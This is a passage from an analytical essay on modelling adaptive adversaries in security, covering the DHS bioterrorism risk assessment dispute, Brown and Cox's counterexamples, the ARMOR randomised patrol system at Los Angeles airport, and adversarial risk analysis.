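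Retraining depends on this supply of examples. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for retraining on limited data requires a fresh sample after every change to the model, and the sample must be much larger when the model uses many features. With ten features and one outcome to predict, halving the permitted error multiplies the required sample by about 2,000. A large mail provider sees millions of messages a day, but a government trying to prevent a biological attack may never have seen one like the next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that nobody can observe how people respond to a model until it is in use. The first sign that the government's defence has failed may therefore be an attack.

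Most of a mail filter's errors also do little harm. Graham's filter missed fewer than five spams in 1,000, and each one annoyed him only for a moment. Since losing a genuine message is much worse, owners can let doubtful messages through and learn from the mistakes. When an attack would be catastrophic, missing it is worse than raising a false alarm. A defence that stops 99.5% of attempts, as Graham's did, has a 9.5% chance of letting through at least one of 20 independent attempts. Its owner would want to stop anything doubtful, which means many more false alarms. Dalvi and colleagues add that in counter-terrorism even collecting the data can require many staff and expensive equipment, and burden millions of people.

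Spam is a business, and filters can make it unprofitable. In 2002 the cheapest way to send a million spams cost about $200, and Graham put the response rate at no more than 15 per million, so each response cost at least $13. If a filter blocks 95% of spam, a spammer has to send 20 times as many messages to reach the same number of people, which raises the cost per response to about $267. Graham hoped that good enough filters would make spammers give up altogether. They haven't, but mail providers have found other ways to raise spammers' costs, such as the requirement Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024 that bulk senders prove their messages really come from the domain they claim.

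Someone planning a single catastrophic attack doesn't need to profit from each attempt, so higher costs may not discourage him as they would a spammer. But they can still limit how often he tries. If each attempt takes a year of work and scarce materials, a defence that forces him to make 20 attempts instead of one may put success out of his reach.

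## The United States bioterrorism risk assessment

When the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk of bioterrorism in 2006, it had almost no past biological attacks to learn from. It instead asked specialists how likely terrorists were to choose each weapon, target and method, and calculated the risk from their answers. The assessment led to a long dispute about whether it is useful to assign a probability to a decision an opponent has not yet made.

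### An event tree for terrorists

In April 2004 a presidential directive required DHS to assess the threat of biological weapons every two years to guide federal spending on biodefence. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) report in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the department gave the work to the Battelle Memorial Institute, a contractor in Ohio. The first assessment covered 27 natural pathogens and one engineered agent, a strain of anthrax resistant to several drugs.

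DHS used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers had developed for nuclear power stations in the 1970s. PRA uses two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial event and works forwards, branching wherever more than one outcome is possible. Each branch has a probability that depends on what has already happened, and a complete path through the tree is a scenario.

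Suppose a group that has decided to attack has a 10% chance of choosing a certain agent, a 20% chance of then obtaining it, a 50% chance of producing enough of it and an 80% chance of evading the police. The probability of the whole path is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8%. If the release would kill 10,000 people, this path adds 80 expected deaths. The agent's risk is the sum of expected deaths over all paths that use it, such as those with different targets.

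The department's tree was far larger. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the 2008 review, lists its 17 stages. The first three are how often the group attacks (four possibilities), the type of target (eight, from large open buildings to letters) and the agent (28), which together produce 4 × 8 × 28 = 896 paths. Later stages cover how the group acquires, produces, dries, transports and spreads the agent, and the authorities' chances to stop or detect it. All 17 stages allow about a billion paths. Many end early, for instance because the group fails to make the agent, so DHS reported between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios per agent.

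Dozens of specialists in biological weapons estimated the probability of each branch in the assessment's event tree, giving a distribution of possible values instead of a single figure. A computer drew one value from each distribution and solved the resulting tree, repeating this 500 times for each biological agent. The assessment treated the terrorists' decisions as chance events, like the failure of a pump.

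The main product was a chart that ranked the 28 agents by expected deaths. DHS intended officials to use it to find gaps in the country's defences and decide which countermeasures deserved more money.

### The National Research Council's criticism

DHS asked the National Research Council of the National Academies to review the method. In 2008 the Council's committee advised DHS not to base any decision on the assessment before correcting the faults.

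In its main objection, the committee argued that the probability of an adversary's decision should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It said analysts should work out what terrorists would do from their aims, their means and the defences they can see. If experts supply the probability directly, it stays the same when the defences change.

Suppose that experts give a 40% chance of an attack with agent X and a 10% chance of one with agent Y, and that either would kill 10,000 people. The expected loss is 5,000 deaths. A new vaccine then cuts the deaths from an attack with X to 1,000. If the attack probabilities stay the same, the expected loss falls to 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,400. But if the terrorists hear of the vaccine and use Y instead of X, the chance of an attack with Y rises to 50% and the expected loss is still 5,000. The tree's estimate of 1,400 is right only if the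 terrorists do not switch. If Y is harder to obtain or use, the expected loss is between 1,400 and 5,000.

Parnell and colleagues, who had all served on the committee, added an argument from the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of airliners as the weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the first, because any detailed scenario has a small probability when there are so many others. If a group were equally likely to choose any of the eight target types and any of the 28 agents, each pair would have a chance of one in 224, but the chances of all the pairs would add up to one. Officials using a large tree would miss a danger only if they looked at its branches singly, or if the experts' figures were too low to begin with.

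The committee also found errors in the mathematics and much needless complexity. Experts gave a spread of probabilities for each branch, although the average alone would have led to the same result. The models of how diseases spread required data that did not exist for any agent on the list. The tree allowed for repeated attacks by the same group, although nearly every assumption in it would have changed after the first attack.

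DHS had also divided all its results by an unpublished constant so that the risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. An official could therefore see that an agent accounted for 30% of the total risk, but not whether that meant 30 expected deaths or 300,000, which might justify very different budgets.

Even with a correct ranking of agents, officials would not have known where to spend. Suppose one agent accounts for 40% of the total risk and another for 10%, and that $100 million would reduce the first risk by 2% or the second by half. Spending the money on the second agent would remove 5% of the total risk, compared with 0.8% for the first. The committee therefore wanted a tool that officials could run quickly to compare possible defences.

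### The defence of expert probabilities

DHS did not accept the main criticism. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended event trees and the use of attack probabilities, but allowed that other methods might also help.

Ezell and colleagues argued that a probability is always a degree of belief, based on what the analyst knows. They saw "no fundamental difference" between an analyst's estimate of a 10% chance of an attack and an engineer's judgement of a new valve's reliability. Neither the analyst nor the engineer claims to have counted attacks or failures.

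They also pointed out that governments act on intelligence with or without numbers, and that verbal estimates can be worse than numerical ones. In 1951 American intelligence officers wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officers responsible, told the State Department that he meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but its officials had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues what they had meant when they agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

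Ezell and colleagues accepted that terrorists adapt. They proposed that experts judge the probabilities under existing defences, then again whenever the government adds a new one. They warned, however, that officials can rarely know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it, so they wanted decision-makers to see the revised risks beside the original ones. They also objected that the Council's alternative assumed terrorists always make the choice that best serves their aims, and derived the attack probabilities from that assumption when it could have used intelligence about real groups.

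The argument about clarity is sound, but it does not answer the Council's objection. With a number, officials know more precisely what an analyst believes, but that belief can still be wrong once the opponent reacts. The proposal to judge the probabilities again does answer the objection, provided that experts can predict the reaction, but Brown and Cox denied that experts generally can.

### Rankings that defeat or fulfil themselves

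Gerald Brown, of the Naval Postgraduate School, had served on the Council's committee. He and the risk analyst Tony Cox replied to the defenders of PRA in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). The paper relies on small invented examples and begins with an attacker who knows the defender's ranking.

Suppose the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because he expects the defender to be ready for them, and the bottom two because he thinks they are too unlikely to succeed. He carries out the third. Whatever order the experts choose, the two attacks they rank most likely have no chance of occurring.

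Another attacker does not know which attack would work, so he trusts the defender's experts and attempts the one they think most likely to succeed. Their ranking predicts his choice only because he follows it. If they had listed the attacks in random order, he would have followed that list, and it would have predicted his choice just as well.

Unlike an earthquake, both attackers respond to the ranking, and the ranking may be the same in both cases. Experts can't tell which attacker they face by studying pathogens more closely. Both examples require the attacker to see the ranking, but DHS originally classified its 2006 report as secret. An attacker might still infer part of the ranking from the vaccines the government buys. Brown and Cox's main example works even if the defender's analysis stays secret.

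### Two attacks and one budget

An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, A or B. Both sides know that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. Without a defence, a successful attack kills 1 million people. The defender has the resources for either a heavy defence against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or a light defence against both, which cuts the deaths from either attack to 200,000. The defences reduce deaths but don't change the chance of success. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he chooses B, the plan more likely to work.

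If the attacker can learn nothing more, he chooses B. With no defence, the expected loss is 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000 lives. A heavy defence against B saves 900,000 lives whenever the attack succeeds, or 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 on average. A light defence against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000. The defender should choose the heavy defence against B, as a conventional PRA would recommend.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, but not whether A will. There is a 60% chance he learns that B will work, in which case he uses it and succeeds. There is a 40% chance he learns that B will fail, in which case he uses A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack with A is therefore 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%.

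Guarding B still saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), but it saves nobody when the attacker uses A. Splitting the defence saves an expected 480,000 lives from attacks with B (0.6 × 800,000) and 96,000 from attacks with A (0.12 × 800,000), a total of 576,000. A defender who ignored the attacker's research would have guarded B and lost 36,000 more lives on average.

The attacker's research makes no difference if it is too weak to change his mind. If he could learn only that B's chance of success was 40% or 80%, and A's 25% or 35%, he would choose B every time, and the defender should guard B. She therefore needs to know what he could find out, and how reliable it would be, more than she needs more precise estimates of the original 30% and 60%.

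Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both plans fully and prefers A if both would work. He uses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. With the remaining probability of 0.28, neither plan would work and he does not attack. The table extends their arithmetic to the expected deaths under every defence.

| Defence | He can research neither plan | He can research B | He can research both |
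|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox conclude that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because only then might he decide not to attack. Their own numbers do not support this. An attack becomes less likely, but every attack he launches succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% when he can research neither plan to 72% when he can research both. The defender's lowest possible loss rises from 60,000 to 144,000.

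The case for splitting the defence also depends on how well a thin defence works. If a thin defence left more than 250,000 deaths, instead of the 200,000 assumed here, guarding B would again be better against an attacker who could research only B. On the other hand, the attacker in this example never reacts to the defence. If he could see the defences and wanted to kill as many people as possible, he would respond to a heavy guard on B by switching to A, causing an expected 300,000 deaths. Against a split defence, he would stay with B and cause an expected 120,000. Splitting would then be better even if he could do no research.

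### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Ezell and colleagues had used the common formula in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. The formula is correct by definition if vulnerability means the chance that an attack succeeds if it takes place. In the example, an analyst could easily use the wrong figure for vulnerability. When the attacker can research B, the threat from B is 60%. An analyst who also enters the original 60% for vulnerability gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 1,000,000, or 360,000 expected deaths. The correct figure is 600,000, because the attacker uses B only after learning that it will work, so the vulnerability is 100%.

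Vulnerability also depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose the chance of getting past a guard varies from day to day, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. An attacker who goes ahead as soon as the chance reaches 50% waits about two days and succeeds 75% of the time. One who holds out for 90% waits about ten days and succeeds 95% of the time. Because the guard is the same in both cases, inspecting it cannot determine which success rate belongs in the formula.

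Past attacks can mislead an analyst in the same way, even when there are thousands of them. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender has records of two types of attack but doesn't know that only some attackers were highly trained.

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
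| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B as with A, but the defender sees only the last row and concludes that A is about four times as dangerous as B. Type A looks worse only because nearly all the elite attackers used it. If the defender strengthens her defenses against A and both groups switch to B, their success rates will about double. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

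It is unclear why the attackers in the example sent 1,000 of their 1,011 elite attacks against A if they knew that B worked better. Attacks on A may have done more damage or been cheaper, in which case the attackers might not switch to B so readily. The figures still show that a past success rate need not predict how a new defence will perform.

Ezell answered in a letter that toy examples do not show that the proposed methods would work on a real assessment, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They added that analysts can't consider knowledge that terrorists have but analysts lack.

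Their first reply is logically correct, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula goes wrong in practice. Their second goes too far if it means that a probability is useless whenever the opponent knows more. The defender in the two-plan example doesn't know what the attacker's research will show, but she only needs to know that the research is possible to work out that he will use A with probability 40% and B with probability 60%. She can then use these probabilities to choose the right defence. Brown and Cox themselves say that the error comes from leaving out the attacker's future information, and that analysts can model this information.

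They also cited evidence that experts forecast badly. In Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political judgement, they said, experts' probabilities for the actions of states, fighters and political leaders were slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to an American military system for predicting crises, which had to be 80% accurate. Its evaluators had found that a naive model could come close to that standard by relying mainly on past events. Such a model scores well because most countries stay at peace or at war from one period to the next, but it misses every outbreak and every end of a conflict. None of this evidence directly concerns terrorists' choice of weapons, but experts have had so few attacks to learn from that it would be surprising if they forecast those choices any better.

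### Choosing a defence without choosing a probability

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation for a defender who does not know what the attacker can find out. The defender lists the attack probabilities consistent with what she knows. Brown and Cox call this list the uncertainty set. For each defence, she finds the largest expected loss that any member of the set would produce, then chooses the defence for which that loss is smallest.

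In the two-plan example, the probability that the attacker uses A is 0 if he can research neither plan, 0.4 if he can research only B, and 0.3 if he can research both. The corresponding probabilities for B are 1, 0.6 and 0.42. In the earlier table, the defender's largest expected loss is 612,000 if she guards A, 342,000 if she guards B and 144,000 if she splits the defence, so she splits it without having to estimate how likely each case is.

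If the attacker can in fact research nothing, splitting the defence leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B. Suppose the defender is sure that the attacker can't research A, and thinks there is a 10% chance that he can research B. Splitting then leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B if he can't research B, and 36,000 fewer if he can, which averages to about 50,000 more. To minimise expected deaths, she should split only if she thinks the chance that he can research B is above 62.5%. Under the robust rule, she should split however small she thinks that chance is, as long as research on B stays in the set of possibilities she considers.

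The results therefore depend heavily on which attacks the defender includes in the set. If she leaves out a third plan because nobody has thought of it, the method offers no protection against it. If she includes every attack that anyone can imagine, she has to prepare for the worst of them and may spend heavily on agents that hardly anyone could produce. Brown and Cox do not say who should choose the attacks or how, but they mention that American military planners consider the worst attacks within an adversary's capabilities. This suggests that experts could set the limits by judging what an opponent could do. That is usually easier than judging what he will choose to do, though experts can get it wrong too.

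A defender can rely less on the set of attacks assessed by paying for defences that work against many attacks. Spare hospital beds help against most biological agents, so an attacker gains less by switching agents than if the defender had bought a vaccine against only one. Brown and Cox make a similar case for resilience, the ability of a system to keep working or recover quickly after damage. They argue that analysts of the electricity grid should ask whether losing a substation could cause a widespread blackout, like the one in the north-eastern United States in 2003, instead of guessing which substation terrorists will choose. DHS's version of PRA rated targets one by one and did not represent how the grid worked.

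### What changed afterwards

After the Council's report in September 2008, DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments, which left the department to decide which ones qualified. It had already revised the method for its 2008 assessment, but Parnell and colleagues thought none of the revisions would have changed the committee's verdict. Three years later, Brown and Cox complained that the department was still promoting PRA and still required grant applicants to submit charts plotting threat against consequence.

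DHS has kept the basic method but widened its scope. The National Academies reported in 2023 that DHS analysts were using event trees for nuclear terrorism, and in 2024 that the department's models covered hundreds of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents, materials and devices. The models also separate international organisations, domestic groups, and small groups or lone actors, with a range of money and technical skill. These categories take better account of capability, but they do not by themselves predict how a group would respond to a new defence.

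The effect on spending is hard to trace. The 2024 committee could not tell how the department's work guided strategy across the government, and found that other agencies either did not know of it or dismissed it. The committee did not assess the quality of the results.

The two recent reports are less critical of PRA than the Council was in 2008. The 2023 report lists PRA as one of several options, alongside game theory and Bayesian models of the attacker, and says each has limits. Game theory requires some knowledge of what adversaries know, want and have. The Bayesian models are better suited to a dispute with a few well-understood opponents, such as North Korea, than to opportunistic terrorists.

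The 2024 report describes a different approach to nuclear war risk at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. Its analysts assess each nuclear-armed adversary's goals, psychology, culture, information and reasoning, and update the assessment daily. They watch how the adversary responds to American exercises and official statements. Terrorist groups planning in secret rarely give analysts such regular evidence. Even for states, the committee thought the method took too little account of how each side's moves affect the other's, and preferred analysts to work through scenarios.

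The same report mentions an obstacle to the proposal that experts should revise their probabilities after every new defence. For long-standing reasons of legal oversight, American intelligence agencies do not collect or analyse information on how adversaries' behaviour interacts with the United States' own plans and choices. The people who know most about what terrorists intend therefore do not work out how a new American defence would change those intentions. The officials who make strategy have to do this, using intelligence reports that were not written for this purpose.

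## Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a computer program called ARMOR to choose at random which roads into the airport they would guard. The bioterrorism assessment had taken the attacker's choice of target as an input, whereas ARMOR calculated that choice from the schedule he could observe. It then searched for the schedule that would minimise the police's losses once he had responded.

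Milind Tambe, who led the project at the University of Southern California, said in an interview with Airport Technology (*Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*) that the airport had six inbound roads and eight terminals, but too few officers to guard every road and too few dogs to patrol every terminal. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) report in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that the police had previously run one all-day checkpoint each day, rotating it between roads in a fixed order. Anyone who noted the order could predict which roads would have no checkpoint. ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) replaced this rotation, and from November 2007 it also scheduled the dog patrols.

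### Committing to a random schedule

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and then chooses his best response. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with fewer patrols than targets. She commits to guarding each target i with some probability cᵢ. The attacker watches until he knows these probabilities, but he can't predict where the patrols will be on a given day. His expected payoff from attacking target i is cᵢ × (his payoff if i is guarded) + (1 − cᵢ) × (his payoff if i is unguarded), and he attacks the target where this is highest. The defender's best schedule is the one that gives her the highest expected payoff when he responds this way.

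In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues use a small game to show why committing first can help. In each cell, the first number is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays A, which gives her one more than B whatever the follower does. He therefore plays C, and she gets 2. But if she commits to tossing a coin between A and B, he expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so he plays D and she gets 3.5 on average.

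This works only if the follower knows about the coin toss. If he doesn't, and still plays C, she gets 1.5, less than if she had never committed. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) therefore mentions legitimate concerns about whether the model suits every security problem. In Los Angeles, coverage of ARMOR on local television and in *Newsweek* helped make the assumption more realistic. Taylor and colleagues saw this publicity as an advantage, since the schedule already allowed for an attacker who knew about ARMOR.

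### One patrol and two targets

Suppose a defender has one patrol and two targets. An attack does 10 units of damage at target 1 and 4 at target 2, or none if the patrol is guarding the target. The attacker wants to do as much damage as he can.

If she always guards target 1, he attacks target 2 and she loses 4. If she tosses a coin each day, he attacks target 1 and she loses 5 on average. If she guards target 1 with probability p, she loses 10(1 − p) on average when he attacks it and 4p when he attacks target 2. He attacks the target with the larger expected loss, so she does best by making the two losses equal. Solving 10(1 − p) = 4p gives p = 5/7 and an expected loss of 20/7, or about 2.86.

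A schedule based on past attacks may be much worse. Suppose all past attacks were on target 2, perhaps because the patrol always stood at target 1. A defender who relies on this record moves the patrol to target 2. The attacker then switches to target 1, and the defender loses 10.

The 5/7 schedule limits her expected loss to 2.86 whichever target he attacks, so it works just as well if he has never watched the patrols. But it relies on him not knowing where the patrol is that day. If he can look before he attacks, he goes to the unguarded target, and she loses 4 on five days out of seven and 10 on the other two, or 5.71 on average. She would then do better to guard target 1 every day and lose 4. A checkpoint that stays on one road all day gives an attacker time to look. ARMOR's checkpoints moved during the day, which made this harder.

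### When a belief about intention is worth acting on

Now suppose an intelligence report suggests the attacker cares only about target 2. Let q be the probability that the report is right. If it is wrong, he wants to do as much damage as possible, as before.

If the defender always guards target 2, she loses nothing when the report is right and 10 when it is wrong, so her expected loss is 10(1 − q). This is less than 2.86 only if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. With q at 80%, relying on the report cuts the expected loss from 2.86 to 2, but she still loses 10 if the report is wrong.

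She can't do better by compromising between the two schedules. As she raises the share of days on which she guards target 1 from zero to 5/7, her expected loss changes linearly, so one of the two schedules is always best. She should randomise if q is 70% and leave target 1 unguarded if it is 73%. Few analysts could defend a distinction between those two probabilities. Sherman Kent's colleagues had used one phrase for probabilities between 20% and 80%.

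To work out the 5/7 schedule, the defender has to estimate how much damage an attack could do at each target, but she doesn't need to know which target the attacker prefers. She still loses more than necessary if her damage estimates are wrong. If an attack on target 2 when it is unguarded would actually do 8 units of damage, the attacker chooses that target and she loses 5.71 on average, whereas the right schedule would have limited her average loss to 4.44.

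### What ARMOR took as input

The police gave ARMOR the number of checkpoints they could staff, the length of each time slot and the number of days to plan for. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) lists the factors that determined the payoffs for each road, which were the chance that a checkpoint there would catch an attacker, the damage he could do by that route, and his capabilities. The chance of catching him falls as traffic increases. The attacker's payoffs were not simply the reverse of the defender's, because even a captured attacker might benefit from the publicity.

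ARMOR also used beliefs about who the attacker might be. The police specified several types of attacker, such as terrorists, smugglers and petty criminals, each with its own payoffs and probability. The game is called "Bayesian" because the defender doesn't know which type she faces. In a test with two types and two checkpoints, the schedule stayed the same as the probability of one type varied from 10% to 90%. ARMOR's schedules may therefore have depended less on beliefs about intention than the two-target example suggests.

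The program then calculated a probability for each combination of checkpoints and drew one at random. Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three locations, A, B and C, where C matters much less than the others. ARMOR might choose A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Officers could force or forbid a checkpoint if they had special information, and the program warned them when this conflicted with its calculations. According to Taylor and colleagues, officers did not change the recommended schedules in practice. The largest game had 784 ways of placing the dogs and eight terminals to attack, and ARMOR could solve it for four types of attacker within 80 seconds.

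The payoffs came from interviews with security experts, and Taylor and colleagues warn that errors in them can completely change the best schedule. To test this, they multiplied all the defender's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the schedule for two changed slightly. This is only mildly reassuring, because multiplying every loss by the same number leaves the targets' relative importance unchanged. In the two-target example, quadrupling the losses to 40 and 16 still gives 5/7. Raising the loss at only one terminal would have been a more demanding test.

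### Evidence that ARMOR worked

Pita and colleagues first compared ARMOR with a schedule that chose every location with equal probability. In their calculations, three dogs scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six dogs assigned with equal probability. But these calculations used ARMOR's own payoffs and its assumption that attackers respond perfectly. ARMOR finds the best schedule under those conditions, so it could not do worse with the same number of dogs. The comparison measures how much protection the simpler schedule loses if the model is right.

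Experiments with people tested the model's assumptions more directly. Volunteers played a computer game in which they tried to take treasure guarded by pirates, and earned more if they played well. Some knew exactly how often the pirates guarded each place, while others knew nothing. ARMOR's schedules beat guarding every place with equal probability in every version of the game, often by a large margin. Newer schedules that exploited common human mistakes did even better against some players. These results show that ARMOR's method doesn't depend on a perfectly rational opponent, although volunteers playing for small rewards may think differently from terrorists.

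Results from the airport itself are harder to interpret. In January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, including 22 guns in one vehicle. A senior police officer told Congress that the airport was safer than it had been 18 months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. But the police had also received a larger security budget and were running several checkpoints at once instead of one, changes that would have produced more finds under almost any schedule. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment.

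Even a reliable count of seizures would be ambiguous, because a better schedule catches more of the people who try to bring in weapons but may also deter others from trying, which reduces the count. Nobody can count the attacks that a schedule deterred. Taylor and colleagues considered switching ARMOR on and off on different days to measure its effect, but called this impractical at best and unethical at worst. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the police were satisfied enough to keep using it for another ten years.

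### Adversarial risk analysis

ARMOR allowed for several types of attacker but assumed that each would choose his best target without error. Adversarial risk analysis, which Banks and colleagues recommend as an alternative to game theory, also allows for uncertainty about how the attacker reasons. The defender simulates many possible attackers and works out what each would do, as in the example of the spammer whose costs were unknown.

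For each pair of a defence d and an attack a, she estimates how likely the possible outcomes are and how much she would mind them, which gives her own expected utility, ψ(d, a). The share of simulated attackers who choose a when they face d is her estimate of p(a | d), the probability of that attack given that defence. She then chooses

d* = argmax over d of Σₐ ψ(d, a) × p(a | d),

which means the defence with the highest expected utility, averaged over the attacks it would provoke. The National Research Council had wanted the attack probabilities to be an output of the analysis, and here they are.

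Suppose, in the two-target example, that the attacker values a successful attack on target 2 at 4, but the defender is unsure how he values target 1 and considers every value from 0 to 20 equally likely. A captured attacker gets nothing. If she guards each target half the time, he attacks target 1 whenever he values it above 4, which happens in 80% of simulations. If she guards target 1 three-quarters of the time, he attacks it only when he values it above 12, which happens in 40%. Her expected loss under this second schedule is 2.5 if he attacks target 1 and 3 if he attacks target 2, so overall it is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8, the lowest of any schedule.

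She would have lost 2.86 with the schedule from the simple game, so the extra analysis reduces her expected loss by only 2%. It also raises her loss from 2.86 to 3 if he is certain to attack target 2. The gain is small because she knows so little about him. If she were 95% sure that he wanted only target 2, she could cut her expected loss to 0.5.

Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty:

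- Aleatory uncertainty concerns the outcome once both sides have acted, such as whether a dog detects a bomb that passes it. Ordinary statistics can deal with this.
- Epistemic uncertainty concerns what the attacker wants, what he has and how likely he thinks he is to succeed.
- Concept uncertainty concerns how he makes his decision. He may calculate an equilibrium, follow a habit or pick at random.

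One way to represent his reasoning is by levels. A level-0 player ignores the opponent's strategy. Each higher-level player assumes that the opponent is one level below and chooses the best response. Suppose the attacker can't observe the patrol. A level-0 defender guards target 2 because past attacks fell there. A level-1 attacker expects this and attacks target 1. A level-2 defender expects that attack and guards target 1, so she loses nothing. But a level-3 attacker would anticipate her choice and attack target 2, and she would lose 4.

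According to Banks and colleagues, experiments suggest that people rarely reason beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. The defender can also simulate several types of attacker instead of assuming a single level. For example, she might assign a probability of one third each to an attacker who seeks an equilibrium, one who reasons at level 0 and one who reasons at level 1.

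### Objections to game theory, and the cost of the alternative

Banks and colleagues raise several objections to game theory, though they consider none of them decisive. It usually assumes that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, which attackers try to hide. It also assumes that opponents calculate perfectly, although experiments show that people do not. Because it prepares for the most damaging response, it can lead to expensive protection against opponents who are less ruthless or less calculating than assumed. Some games also have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose between them.

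The objection about hidden aims matters little in the two-target game, because the 5/7 schedule limits the loss whatever the attacker wants. It is more serious for ARMOR, because the police had to estimate the attacker's payoffs separately from their own. The objection about avoidable losses applies to both. In the two-target game, for example, the 5/7 schedule loses 2.86 against an attacker who wants only target 2, a loss that a better-informed defender could have avoided.

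Adversarial risk analysis needs even more estimates. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) works through an invented case in which an organisation fears an attack by one of its own employees. The organisation can choose one of three initial defences, and the employee can choose a small, medium or large attack. To simulate his choice, the organisation has to specify 99 probability distributions, covering how he would value each result, how likely he thinks he is to succeed or be caught, and how he expects the organisation to respond.

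Modelling the employee's problem changed the recommendation. When the organisation guessed the attack probabilities directly, staff training and information security came out best. When it derived them from the employee's problem, the best option was software to detect unusual activity and trace data. But when Joshi and colleagues added the effect of the organisation's culture, training came out best under both methods. The choice of what to include therefore affected the recommendation as much as the model of the attacker did.

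Banks and colleagues say the method's recommendations tend to be more robust than those of game theory, because they allow for uncertainty about the attacker instead of relying on single estimates. Joshi and colleagues were more cautious, writing that there was not yet a way to check how much errors in the inputs affect the result.

The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of targets. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, considered two sides that each divide their resources among several targets in steps of 10%. An exact solution takes more than a million computations with two targets and about 10 quadrillion with five. El-Amine therefore proposed an approximate method, which found the best defence in a test case where the exact answer was known.

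A defender can save effort by simulating only the threats that involve a choice. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, did this for a company with 60 staff and 90 computers. They treated fires and ordinary computer viruses as chance events, because most viruses are not aimed at a particular victim. The only threat they modelled as a decision was a competitor's attempt to overload the company's website. The result combines a peacetime model of fires and viruses with a wartime model of the competitor.

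*Modeling Adversaries and Strategic Stability* (Reinhardt, 2016) sets all such models the more modest goal of understanding when an adversary would have a reason to act, rather than predicting what he will do. It also distinguishes the probability that someone in a large group will do something from the probability that a particular person will. There are enough records of crime overall to estimate the first, but too few on a terrorist planning a single attack to estimate the second.

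### Fare evaders and poachers

After ARMOR, Tambe's group built IRIS, which has helped assign air marshals to US flights since 2009, and PROTECT, which schedules Coast Guard patrols in several ports. The Coast Guard found that PROTECT made its patrols less predictable. It also recorded more illicit activity in port without extra resources, but that increase is as ambiguous as the seizures in Los Angeles.

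*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) notes that researchers could not run controlled experiments against real terrorists. They could run them against fare evaders on the Los Angeles rail system, since there were many every day. The first patrol schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The researchers then built a version that could adjust to delays and compared it with the usual patrols over 21 days in 2013. Perrault and colleagues report that officers using it caught significantly more fare evaders. Three weeks may not have given passengers time to learn the new pattern, so the trial is better evidence of how well the patrols catch people than of how passengers adapt.

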